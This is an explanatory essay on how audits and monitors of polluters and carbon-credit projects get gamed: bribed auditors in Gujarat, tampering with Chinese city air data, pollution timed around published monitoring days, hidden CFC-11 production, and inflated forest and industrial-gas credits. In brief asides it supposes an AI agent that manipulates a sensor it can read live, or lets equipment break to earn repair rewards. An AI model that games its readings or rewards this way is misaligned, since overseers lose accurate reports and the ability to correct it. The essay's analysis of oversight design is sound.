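When the board chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it suspected most. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. Using a model fitted to the experiment's data, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The board's staff also seem to have known things that were missing from their own measurements, because they later made more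 inspections of plants where the researchers had found high pollution, although the researchers had not shared those readings. Even so, the researchers judged the board's information to be poor and concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

Random checks worked well on the auditors but poorly on the plants because the checks had different purposes. A random back-check measures how often an auditor misreports, and the auditor cannot predict which readings the colleges will repeat. Inspectors who can make only a few visits and want to stop the worst pollution do better by visiting the plants they suspect. An overseer of contractors or AI agents might set aside some visits for random checks and others for following up suspicions.

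Neither experiment included a regulator that never acted, so it is unclear how far honest audits alone would have reduced pollution, though both suggest very little. In the audit experiment, the plants that responded were those most at risk of closure. The economists also arranged for the board to send some plants a letter restating their legal obligations, and it had no detectable effect on pollution.

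### Audits of suppliers' factories

The board's experience could be specific to one poorly functioning market, where auditors often charged less than the required measurements cost. Clothing and electronics brands face a similar problem when they hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits that one large auditing company carried out at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries.

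Audits listed 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the brand paid, which meant 5.9 instead of 6.5 for an average audit. They also listed 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the same factory before. A returning auditor may have befriended the managers, or may recheck old problems and overlook new ones. Teams with more training in auditing found more violations, and all-male teams found fewer than mixed or all-female ones. Auditors found only slightly more violations on unannounced visits than on announced ones, and the difference could be due to chance.

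These comparisons control for lasting differences between factories, such as size and industry, but nobody randomly assigned who paid for each audit. Suppliers sometimes paid because they wanted a certificate, and a factory might tidy up before applying for one. Above all, the researchers had no back-checks, so they could not fully determine whether a shorter list of violations came from a lenient auditor or a safer factory.

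The effect of payment also looks much smaller than the misreporting in Gujarat, though the studies measured different things. One likely reason is that the brand usually decided who would pay, and the same company did the audit either way. A supplier that pays but cannot easily switch auditors has less influence over the auditor than a Gujarat plant had. If this explains the difference, choosing the auditor may matter more than paying for the audit, but nobody has tested the two separately in an experiment.

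A small average difference can also hide a disastrous failure. Short and colleagues cite a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers. Some were trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows, which anyone checking the building against the standard should have noticed.

### The reform after 2015

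Gujarat adopted much of the experiment as policy. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the board's new guidelines require random assignment of auditors and a second check of their work. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the experiment, adds that auditors receive a predetermined fee. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors across the state, so neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits which plant. Plants once again pay for their audits, but at a fixed price.

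The survival of the rules does not show that the auditors stayed honest. J-PAL's summary, last updated in September 2022, describes the statewide system but mentions neither a bonus for accuracy nor any new comparison of audits with back-checks. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that its effects might fade, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. The colleges and audit firms would have had little time to get to know each other during the study, but in a permanent system they may meet year after year.

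## Automatic monitors and air measurements as checks on official reports

Gujarat's reform still relied on people to take every reading. An automatic instrument leaves less room for favours. China introduced automatic air monitors in its cities in the 2010s to counter suspected tampering by local officials.

### Chinese cities before and after automation

China's central government gave local governments targets for cleaner air and rewarded success, but let them report their own results, according to VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020), an interview with the economist Guojun He. From about 2008 to 2012, cities counted their own "Blue Sky Days", when an air pollution index stayed within a cutoff. Slides from ABFER (2026), a network of finance and economics researchers in Asia, cite earlier research that found reported values bunching at the cutoff, much as auditors' readings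 in Gujarat bunched below the legal limit. Between 2013 and 2015, China built about 1,500 automatic monitoring stations in 367 cities.

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) estimated how much pollution had gone unreported before Cities switched to automatic monitoring. They compared levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, reported just before and just after each switch. Because cities switched on different dates, events such as rain or a factory closure were unlikely to push readings in the same direction at each switch. Across 654 comparisons, reported PM10 rose by 35% at the switch and stayed higher.

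The American Economic Association, which published the study, gives the average rise as 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, or roughly 30% of the level after the switch. Estimates showed a rise in more than 70% of the cities, and in 33 of them it was too large to put down to chance, so a few dishonest cities could not have produced the pattern.

The jump alone does not prove tampering, because the new instruments might have read higher than the old ones in the same air. But Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities, and a change of equipment would probably have affected rich and poor cities alike. They also found more in cities with dirtier air. That fits tampering, since those cities had more pollution to hide, but it would also fit an instrument error that grows with pollution.

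Residents seem to have acted on the new figures, as online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation.

### One day in six

Satellites give verifiers a record that cities can't edit and that continues when ground monitors are off. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to test whether American air was dirtier on days without official measurements.

The US Clean Air Act sets limits on particles in outdoor air, and the EPA uses ground monitors to decide whether each county meets them. If a county fails, a factory that wants to expand there must install the cleanest available technology whatever it costs, and the area can lose federal money for roads. Yet from 2001 to 2013, 42% of particle monitors ran only one day in six. Most of them collected particles on a filter that a technician had to fetch and send to a laboratory. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a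 site cost about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 with daily monitoring. The EPA published the calendar of monitoring days before each year began.

Zou's satellite data came from an instrument that measures how much sunlight particles in the air scatter and absorb. It took one snapshot of each area at about 10:30 in the morning, in squares ten kilometres wide. That is a crude substitute for a monitor on any single day, but Zou had 13 years of snapshots around 1,193 sites. The six-day schedule falls on each day of the week in turn, so weekend traffic cannot explain a difference between days on and off the schedule, and little else in a county repeats every six days.

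| Sites | How much dirtier the air was on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| Monitored one day in six | 1.6% |
| The same, after a month with particle levels above the annual limit | More than 7% |
| Monitored one day in three | Less than 0.3%, which could be chance |
| Monitored every day | No detectable difference between the same calendar days |
| Monitors for hazardous pollutants without a legal limit, mostly on the one-in-six calendar | No detectable difference |
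| One-in-six sites that later closed | About 2.1% before closure, none afterwards |

The average gap of 1.6% is small, about the difference between weekdays and weekends. It is convincing because it appeared only where a monitor ran on a set schedule and its readings could lead to a penalty. When a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days that would have been monitoring days and barely changed on the others. People had apparently been cutting pollution on monitoring days rather than moving it to the next day.

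Zou doubts that factories coordinated this on their own. A county's reading depends on many polluters, and factories rarely know last month's results. Local governments do know them and can issue "Action Day" warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue such a warning on a monitoring day. That accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so warnings can hardly be the whole explanation. Some industries could also adjust more easily. The counties with the largest gaps tended to have wood product factories, which often run below full capacity, and the American Economic Association also mentions mining.

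This did not require anyone to falsify a reading. The monitors correctly measured the air on the days they ran, and the error came from treating those days as typical. Volkswagen needed software to recognise a test, but anyone in these counties could look up the monitoring days on a website.

The same problem appears in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025). The office compared air quality around 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020 on days when the monitors were on and days when they were off. Pollution was about 9% higher on off days near monitors that ran one day in three, and about 4% higher near monitors that were supposed to run daily. The result for monitors that ran one day in six was inconclusive.

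These findings differ from Zou's, which showed almost no gap at sites that monitored one day in three. The two studies used different years and different data. The inspectors used a model that combined satellite data with weather records and readings from ground monitors, so their comparison was not fully independent of the monitors under test. Daily sites had no scheduled days off, so a published calendar cannot explain their 4% gap. Local agencies might have scheduled maintenance for days when they expected bad air, but heavy smoke might also have disabled instruments. The inspectors stressed that their results did not show malicious behaviour at any particular site.

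Still, the gaps could affect whether a site meets the legal limit. The inspectors found 173 sites with worse air on off days, and 31 of them would have gone from meeting the limit to exceeding it if those days had counted. Although industry representatives had told the EPA that timing production around monitors would not be worthwhile, the agency agreed to restrict access to the calendar and to screen for suspicious sites with other data. State and local agencies will still receive the calendar because their technicians need it. Zou's evidence points partly to local governments, so the restriction may not reach everyone with a motive to exploit the calendar. Daily monitoring would do more, and it has become common. The share of fine-particle sites on an intermittent schedule fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023.

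### Live readings and missing readings

Polluters can also game continuous monitors if they can watch the readings. In 2017, Texas regulators gave a company air data at five-minute intervals, nearly in real time. According to a media report cited by the EPA Office of Inspector General, the company allegedly used the data to change its emissions so that a nearby monitor would detect less pollution. Regulators in Oklahoma, where the company also had a plant, had given it similar access but withdrew that access after receiving an allegation that a company was changing its operations to keep readings under the limit. An AI agent that could read a sensor's live output while working would have the same opportunity to manipulate the readings.

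Automation protects a reading after the instrument has taken it, but the instrument measures only the air at its inlet. If someone sprays water around a station or closes the road beside it, the station will accurately measure air that is cleaner than the air in the rest of the city. A second instrument some distance away, or a satellite, would help expose this, because cleaning the air over a whole district is much harder than cleaning it around one inlet.

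A local agency can also turn the monitor off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) develops a test for this using the agencies' own pollution warnings. A warning shows that the agency expected bad air, so a monitor that tends to miss readings at those times deserves a closer look. The EPA's air quality office tried a related screen in 2022. It found no general tendency for the network to lose data on dirty days, but 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites and 36 of 1,536 ozone sites had more missing readings on those days. Ordinary audits are unlikely to detect this pattern. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's monitoring agency, the EPA examined about 20 data points. The inspectors estimated that the agency would submit 446,004 for fine particles alone over the three years such an audit covers.

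Collusion can also continue after new technology is introduced. In a newer study of pollution control in China, discussed in ABFER's slides, a reform led to new collusive ties through procurement, and then to under-reporting. Whoever controls the contract for buying and maintaining the instruments has some of the influence that the plants in Gujarat had over their auditors.

### A banned gas in the air

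CFC-11, a chemical once widely used in insulating foam, destroys ozone high in the atmosphere. Countries agreed to end its production by 2010 under a treaty called the Montreal Protocol. Governments report their production to the United Nations, and the reported total was close to zero from 2006 onward.

A global network run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration measures the gas at remote sites, far from factories. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used its data to estimate emissions without relying on anyone's report. The principle resembles a bank balance:

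emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air

By the mid-2010s, the air held roughly 230 molecules of CFC-11 per trillion molecules of air. The gas lasts about 57.5 years on average, so about 4 of those 230 should have disappeared each year. The measured concentration was falling by only about 1 a year, so new emissions must have been replacing about 3. The researchers used more detailed models, which divide the atmosphere into boxes and track how gas moves between them. They estimated that emissions rose from about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

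Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere, where the gas breaks down, could also have slowed its decline without any new emissions. The researchers simulated this with weather records and concluded that it might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. It could not explain all of it, because the concentration gap between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, and in the simulations that gap widened only when emissions increased. Most emissions come from the north, so extra gas builds up there before it spreads south.

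Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 and not reporting it. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators also leaks the gas, but leaks could explain the measurements only if the share of stored gas escaping each year had doubled in 15 years, even though American emissions had fallen. They judged that improbable. Their data did not show whether any government knew about the production.

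The first clue to the location of the CFC-11 emissions came from Mauna Loa, a mountain observatory in Hawaii. Some autumn air there arrives from eastern Asia and carries other industrial gases. After 2012, but not before, CFC-11 rose and fell together with those gases.

### How wind models turn a concentration into a location

Hawaii is too far from Asia for measurements there to show which country was responsible. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan are much closer. In Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, the atmospheric scientist Matthew Rigby says that instruments at the two stations recorded spikes of CFC-11 when plumes of polluted air passed over. The spikes grew after 2012, while measurements at stations outside Asia suggested that nearby emissions were falling.

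To find the source of a spike, researchers subtract the background, the concentration in clean air, from the reading. They then use weather records to work out where the air was in the previous days. A computer model divides the map into squares and calculates how much each tonne emitted in a square would have added to the reading at the station.

Suppose there are only two possible source regions, A and B. On Monday the air came only from A, and the model calculates that every 1,000 tonnes a year emitted there would add 2 units to the reading. The reading was 6 units above background, so A must emit 3,000 tonnes a year. On Tuesday the air crossed both regions, and every 1,000 tonnes would add 1 unit if emitted in A and 2 if emitted in B. The reading was 7 units above background. A accounts for 3 of them, which leaves 4 for B, so B emits 2,000 tonnes a year.

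Real maps have many squares, and both the readings and the weather records contain errors, so the researchers look for the emissions map that best reproduces a long series of readings. A second station helps because the same plume reaches it by a different path. The method cannot locate a source if air from it seldom reaches a station.

Rigby and colleagues reported in 2019 that annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017, or 40 to 60% of the global increase. The researchers' own account, Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, places most of the rise in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The researchers could not tell from the measurements which factory or even which industry was responsible, although press and campaign reports had already pointed to Chinese foam makers. They also could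 not locate the rest of the global increase.

China inspected factories in 2018 and 2019, closed some illegal production and announced tougher enforcement. Annual global emissions of CFC-11 fell by about 18,000 tonnes from 2018 to 2019, roughly a quarter, and were back near their 2008–2012 level. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) found that emissions from that region had also returned to their earlier level, about 5,000 tonnes a year. Enforcement probably explains the fall, which came too early to be caused by coronavirus lockdowns. But inspectors had found only small amounts of illegal production compared with the rise measured in the atmosphere, so the inspections alone would have suggested a minor problem.

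Air measurements were a strong check because producers could not alter the air at every station, and knowing the sampling schedule would not have helped them. But the first paper on the rise in emissions appeared in 2018, about five years after the rise began. Much of the new gas probably went into foam, which will leak it for decades, so measured emissions also understate production.

### Methane satellites and unanswered alerts

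Methane from oil and gas sites is easier to trace because satellites can photograph large plumes close to their source. Companies have usually calculated their emissions instead of measuring them. They count valves, tanks, wells and miles of pipe and multiply each count by a standard leak rate, so a tank with a hatch left open counts the same as a sealed one. Thomas Lauvaux, an atmospheric scientist quoted in Chemistry World's *Atmospheric monitoring highlights large under-estimates in reported methane emissions*, says these rates are biased because they don't reflect how real equipment behaves.

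Countries use a similar method for their reports to the United Nations. Salata Institute's *New tool lets anyone audit a country's methane claims* (2026) describes open software that compares those reports with satellite data. Salata Institute's *Worldwide National Methane Emissions* summarises a study of 161 countries for 2023, which estimated that human-caused methane emissions were 15% higher than reported and those from oil and gas were 32% higher. In 44 countries, the estimate exceeded the reported total by more than half. The researchers used the official reports as one of their inputs, so the estimates are not completely independent of the claims. The gap doesn't show dishonesty, since a country can follow the accepted method exactly and still report too little.

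According to OGN News, companies in a United Nations partnership are set to use real-world measurements to track a third of the emissions from global oil and gas production.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) also runs the Methane Alert and Response System, which tells governments and companies about large leaks. A company that receives an alert can no longer claim it didn't know about the leak. According to Baker's *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane 'super-emitters' since 2023*, the system uses data from 35 satellite instruments. UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) explains that AI helps to identify the plumes.

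Most of the alerts have gone unanswered. Reuters' *Super-warming methane gas is being tackled too slowly, UN says* (2025) put the response rate at 12% of 3,500 alerts, up from 1% a year earlier. By July 2026 it had reached only 13%, according to Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026). UNEP wants 80% by 2030. Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026) reports that ten countries have already reached that rate, so the obstacle elsewhere is probably not the quality of the satellite data. UNEP cannot fine an operator or close a well, so its alerts, like the honest audits in Gujarat, work only if someone else acts on them.

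National regulators have more power, but they do not always want the information. *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever* (Spark Climate Solutions, October 2026) notes that the EPA plans to propose rescinding its Super Emitter Program, which targets large methane leaks.

A response to an alert also does not mean that the leak was repaired. By November 2026, UNEP had confirmed action on 46 major sources in 13 countries, five of them since June, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). UNEP compares the climate benefit of such action to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year. UNEP runs the alert system and wants to expand it, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers. A satellite can show that a plume has gone, but not how long the leak would have lasted without an alert.

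## Carbon credits for forests and industrial gases: savings measured against a baseline

Sellers of carbon credits face the same difficulty: they have to show that gas would have escaped, or trees would have been lost, without their projects. Buyers mostly use the credits to offset their own emissions, tonne for tonne. A saving is *additional* if it would not have happened without the income from credits. If it would have happened anyway, the credit does not offset the buyer's emissions.

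### How a forecast becomes a credit

A developer runs the project, for example by patrolling a forest or helping farmers use land that is already cleared. A standard-setter writes the rules, registers projects and issues the credits. An auditor checks whether the project followed the rules, and a buyer, usually a company, uses the credits. Verra, the largest standard-setter in the voluntary market, had issued more than 1.3 billion credits by July 2025, according to its *Beyond the Headlines*.

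The buyer pays the developer, and the developer hires and pays the auditor. The standard-setter typically collects a fee for each credit it issues, as West, Alford-Jones and colleagues explain in *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (2025). The developer and the standard-setter therefore earn more when a project receives more credits, and the auditor needs developers to hire it again. A buyer that mainly wants to advertise a product as carbon-neutral may also accept worthless credits if they are cheap.

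Suppose a developer forecasts that a forest will lose 1,000 hectares of trees over the next few years without protection. With protection, it loses 700, so the developer receives credit for saving 300. But similar unprotected forests lost only 750 hectares for every 1,000 forecast. The project therefore saved only 50 hectares, and five of every six credits are for trees that nobody was going to cut down. An inspector who measured the protected forest would confirm the 700-hectare loss but would not detect the excess credits.

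The forecast of 1,000 hectares is the baseline. Under the rules that most existing forest projects used, the developer chose a reference area, measured how fast it had lost trees, and used a model to project future losses. The baseline then usually stayed fixed for ten years. A developer could inflate it deliberately, but an honest developer could also set it too high by projecting a rapid loss that was about to slow. Some of the models were very inaccurate. In nine projects that West and colleagues cite, the most accurate model scored 11.7%, where 100% means an exact match with past deforestation, and three scored below 1%.

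### Rebuilding the baseline from comparable forest

Researchers can estimate a baseline retrospectively from what happened to similar land without a project. In one common technique, the *synthetic control*, they choose many unprotected areas and give each a weight, such as 60% for one and 40% for another, so that the areas' weighted average rate of tree loss matches the project area's rate before the project began. They then compare the two rates over the following years. If crop prices rise or the government cracks down on illegal logging, the change should affect both alike, so any gap that opens up between them is an estimate of the project's effect.

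In *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (2020), West, Börner and colleagues applied this technique to 12 projects. (REDD+ schemes pay for reduced emissions from deforestation and forest degradation.) They built the comparison areas from registered rural properties with similar access, terrain and past deforestation. They also ran placebo tests, which apply the method to land without a project to see how large a gap can arise by chance. Four projects had consistently less deforestation than their comparison areas, but only one of them, Maísa, had a gap larger than chance would explain. Even there, nearly 40% of the 50,000 credits issued might not have been additional.

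Much of the inflation came from events outside the projects. Brazil sharply reduced deforestation in the Amazon between 2004 and 2012, but most of the baselines projected that the earlier losses would continue, so the projects received credit for a fall that was largely due to government policy. The developers of a project in the territory of the Suruí people worked out their baseline with local residents, and it was the only one that forecast less deforestation than later occurred on the comparison land. That project still failed to keep out illegal loggers and miners.

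*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and Zambia. None of these countries had a nationwide fall in deforestation like Brazil's. For each project, the researchers looked for areas with similar features and similar tree loss within ten kilometres of their borders, and weighted them to reproduce the project area's history. After they dropped sites without a good match, 26 remained, and six of these showed some evidence of reduced deforestation.

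Eighteen projects had published enough data for an estimate of their credits. Their developers' forecasts implied up to 89 million credits by 2020. When the researchers used forest losses in the comparison areas instead, they could justify 5.5 million credits, or 6.2% of that total. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset emissions, almost three times as many as the researchers could justify.

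### Which objections change the estimate

Verra has called the result discredited. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed criticism in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, and asked for the study to be retracted or heavily revised. One of them lists a Verra advisory group among his affiliations, and several work for Space Intelligence, whose chief scientist Verra cites in its own defence. Their objections are specific enough to check, and some matter much more than others.

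Two of the objections concern arithmetic. The 2023 study compared its estimated savings with the 89 million credits that developers had forecast, although the projects had issued only 65 million. It also converted hectares into tonnes using baseline figures that wrongly included deforestation from before the projects began. Mitchard and colleagues calculate that correcting both errors raises the share of credits supported by real savings from 6.1%, the figure in the study's final version, to 9.8%. They concede that this is still far from 100%.

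Another objection concerns the satellite map of tree loss. Suppose the map detects a share *d* of real deforestation and wrongly marks a share *f* of standing forest as lost. When a project area is compared with a control area of the same size, the map will show

measured saving = (*d* − *f*) × true saving

For wet tropical forest, the map's makers estimate that *d* is 0.83 and *f* is 0.002, so the map shows about 83% of the true saving. Correcting for this would raise 9.8% to about 12%. But in drier parts of Africa, another study found values of 0.19 and 0.08, so the map would show only 11% of the saving, which could matter a great deal for the African projects. A measured saving of zero would still be zero after correction, but with a map this inaccurate, a real saving could be too small to distinguish from noise.

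The choice of comparison areas is the most serious problem in judging a single project. One project in the Democratic Republic of Congo protected dense rainforest inside a logging concession. Three of its four comparison areas were mostly savanna, the fourth was rainforest more than 600 kilometres away, and none was in a logging concession. When Mitchard and colleagues removed one step from the selection of comparison areas for a project in Colombia, an apparent saving of 7,000 hectares became an apparent loss of 2,500. Twenty-four of 30 sites failed stricter tests of whether each comparison area had followed the same path as its project before the project began.

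If poor matching explained the low total, better matching should produce a much higher one. Mitchard and colleagues suggested comparing small squares of land rather than whole project areas, as Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues had done in 2022. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) used the 2022 results to calculate that 42% of the credits were real. Part of the gap between the two studies arose because they covered different projects. For the 26 projects that both covered, the share of real credits was 18.5% with small squares and 10.5% with synthetic controls.

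Two newer studies also found support for only a small share of the credits. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked at 52 projects. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects.

| Study | Projects with usable data | Share of credits or claimed savings supported |
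|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues, 2023 | 18 | 6%, or about 10% after corrections to the arithmetic |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, 2022 | 35 | 42% |
| Tang and colleagues | 52 | 13% |
| Swinfield and colleagues | 44 | 9% |

These results overlap, since Swinfield and colleagues included data from all the other studies and West is one of their co-authors. The results also range from 6% to 42%, so no single figure deserves much trust. But the true figure could be close to 100% only if several methods shared a very large error.

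In the same synthesis, deforestation was lower than in the comparison areas for 36 of the 44 projects, although the difference was statistically clear in only 12. The average project claimed about four times its estimated saving, though three claimed too little. For all credits together, the ratio of claimed to estimated savings was higher, at 10.7 (margin of error 5.4 to 26.5), because a few projects with very inflated baselines issued a large share of the credits. Without the nine biggest issuers, the ratio falls to about four.

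Swinfield and colleagues also tested the objection about satellite maps. In 36 project areas, a European Union map detected more deforestation than the developers' own maps, with a median of 0.26% of the forest a year against 0.17%. Mitchard and colleagues had criticised a different map, so this result does not show whether that one was accurate. The comparison did not cover the developers' reference areas, because the developers had not published figures for them. But evaluations that used the European map found inflated credits too.

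The inflation seems to come mainly from the reference areas and the forecasts. One Peruvian project used land just outside its border as its reference area. The researchers measured remoteness by travel time to the nearest healthcare, which averaged 14 hours from the reference area and more than 25 hours from the project's own forest. Loggers and farmers could reach the reference area more easily, and it had already lost more of its trees.

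For 17 projects with maps of their reference areas, Swinfield and colleagues rebuilt the claimed saving step by step. The independent comparison gave a median saving of 0.18% of the forest a year. Using the developers' reference areas raised it to 0.64%, and allowing for the lower losses on the developers' own maps lowered it to 0.35%. The projects had claimed 0.95%. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the forecasting models, but with only 17 projects, the contribution of each factor is very uncertain.

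### Other kinds of project

Probst and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which had issued almost a billion credits, about a fifth of all those issued to date. They estimated that less than 16% of these credits represented real reductions. For each project, they aimed to calculate

real share = *A* × (*B* − *P* − *L*) / *C*

*B* is the emissions that would have occurred without the project, *P* is the emissions that did occur, and *C* is the credits issued. *A* ranges from 0, if the project would have gone ahead without credits, to 1. *L* is leakage, the emissions the project pushes elsewhere, for instance when loggers move to the next valley. Measured in hectares instead of tonnes, the real share for the forest in the earlier example is (750 − 700) / 300, or 17%. If the displaced loggers cleared 30 hectares elsewhere, the real share drops to 7%.

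Developers usually assume little leakage. West and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which 75 forest projects deducted an average of 2.6% for activities that moved elsewhere and 4.4% for market effects. A separate review of the forest sector put average leakage at 39.6%, though its estimates ranged from below zero to 100%.

| Type of project | Estimated real share of credits |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
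| Protecting forests from clearance | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial waste gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No statistically clear reduction |
| Changes to forest management in the United States | No statistically clear reduction |

The wind farms show that a project can be real and its credits still worthless, if it would have been built without them. The turbines exist and generate electricity. Researchers compared 1,494 Chinese projects that received money from credits with others built without it, and found no clear evidence that the credited ones were less profitable. Selling credits brings in little compared with selling electricity, so the credits probably rarely decided whether anyone built a wind farm.

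In the American forests, the baseline was often the average carbon per hectare for that type of forest in the region. Owners who had cut fewer trees than average for decades could enrol their land and earn credits without changing anything. Even an accurate regional average can be the wrong baseline for the landowners who choose to join.

The 16% is not a rate for the whole market, because researchers have studied some types of project closely and others hardly at all. The figures for industrial gases come from only a handful of plants. The estimate may be too low in one respect, since Probst and colleagues counted the wind and American forest projects as having achieved nothing, and a study can miss a small real effect. In other respects it is too high. It leaves out the risk that a protected forest later burns down and cases where two parties claim the same reduction, and few of the underlying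 studies measured leakage.

### Plants that made more gas in order to destroy it

In the forest projects, the developer forecast the baseline. In some chemical plants, the operator could change it by running the plant differently.

Plants that make the chemical HCFC-22 produce HFC-23 as a waste gas. Plants that make sulphur hexafluoride (SF6) release some of it as waste. Both gases warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty agreed in 1997, allowed plants to earn credits for destroying them. Destroying them was cheap, and the carbon-market specialist Lambert Schneider told Scientific American that "you get thousands of credits for every tonne destroyed" (*Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*). A plant could therefore make money by producing more waste gas to destroy.

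Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, examined 19 HFC-23 projects under the Clean Development Mechanism, the treaty's scheme for developing countries. At two plants, the rules barred the operators from claiming credits for certain periods, and the plants generated less waste gas during those periods. Two plants are a small sample, but comparing each plant with itself rules out differences in equipment or location as the explanation.

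Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found a larger effect in Russia, under a parallel scheme for industrialised countries called Joint Implementation. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports that one plant's rate of SF6 waste generation rose from a historical 2% to 16.9% after it began to claim credits. If the plant made 1,000 tonnes of its product a year, its waste would have risen from 20 tonnes to 169. A meter on the incinerator would correctly record 169 tonnes, and an auditor could confirm that the meter was accurate. But only 20 tonnes would have existed without the scheme, so only 12% of the credits would be real.

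The plant destroyed the extra gas, so the gas itself did not warm the planet, but the credits did harm by allowing buyers in other countries to emit more. An AI agent rewarded for every breakdown it repairs would have a similar reason to let equipment break down, and its repair records could still be accurate.

Schneider proposed calculating credits from an ambitious benchmark for how much waste a plant should produce, which can remove much of this incentive. If the benchmark were 1.5%, the plant in the example would receive credit for 15 tonnes however much it generated. The Clean Development Mechanism's board revised its method, but demand for the credits had dried up and most plants stopped claiming them before using the new version.

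Oversight of the Russian plants had been weaker. Yeo reports that the operators or authorities removed safeguards against this behaviour at three of the four plants, and that the fourth never had any. Under Joint Implementation, national governments issued 97% of credits without international supervision. Russia's emissions had fallen so far after the Soviet collapse that it could sell credits for savings that never happened and still meet its own target. Kollmuss and Schneider rated 97% of Germany's credits as sound. One likely reason is that a country with a demanding target would have had to offset every false credit with a real cut elsewhere.

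### Why auditors approved the projects

Auditors had approved many projects with inflated baselines. Giles and Coglianese (2025) blame the structure of the market more than the individual firms in their *Science* editorial, *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*. For a longer report, they looked up who had audited 95 Verra projects already known to have overstated their credits. According to their account, reproduced in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*, 21 of the 33 auditors then approved by Verra had taken part in at least one of the projects' 305 audits.

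This count shows that the failures were not confined to a few bad firms, but it is weak evidence of how often each firm failed. With 305 audits spread across the firms, even a fairly careful firm could easily have worked on one of these projects. Verra replied that four auditors were responsible for most of the problem approvals, and that the 95 projects were less than 4% of its total. Giles and Coglianese answer that they never presented the 95 as typical. Their evidence that payment biases auditors comes mainly from other fields, though the Gujarat experiment supports the same conclusion.

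Payment is only part of the explanation. Even a scrupulous auditor could have approved many of the inflated baselines, because auditors check whether a project has followed the standard-setter's rules, and the rules were loose. One of Verra's methods did not specify how closely a reference area had to match the project in its exposure to deforestation. Developers could also choose among several approved methods. Swinfield and colleagues found that for most projects, another approved method, or the same one with different settings, could have given a more believable figure.

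Verra and the auditors say an audit provides less than some of the market's own advertising suggests. Giles and Coglianese quote assurances, some from Verra, that auditors make sure a project's climate benefits are real. In its reply, Verra describes a narrower job, which is to check whether a project has credibly followed the rules. The auditors' trade association went further and wrote that the integrity of credits "remains the responsibility of the program operator", meaning the standard-setter. A buyer who took the audit as proof of a real saving had misunderstood what the auditor was checking.

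Even strict rules leave room for judgement. Giles told Mongabay (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025) that a single audit can involve more than 100 judgements. Ten decisions that each raise the claimed saving by 5% would together raise it by 63%, and an auditor might find each one defensible. Giles and Coglianese stress that this can happen without dishonesty, because people tend to read ambiguous evidence in favour of whoever is paying them.

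Auditors also missed breaches of fairly clear rules. West and colleagues (2025) cite a review of 18 forest projects in which auditors frequently failed to notice violations of safeguards for local communities. When they did notice, they often accepted the developer's explanation and required no real change. Competition for work had led some audit firms to send fewer or less experienced people for shorter visits.

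### Can better auditing repair the system?

Giles and Coglianese argue that it cannot. Developers, standard-setters, auditors and buyers all benefit from more credits, so none of them has a strong reason to insist on fewer. Better methods would help, but biased auditors would still have to make judgements. Verra can discipline auditors, but it also earns more when they approve more credits.

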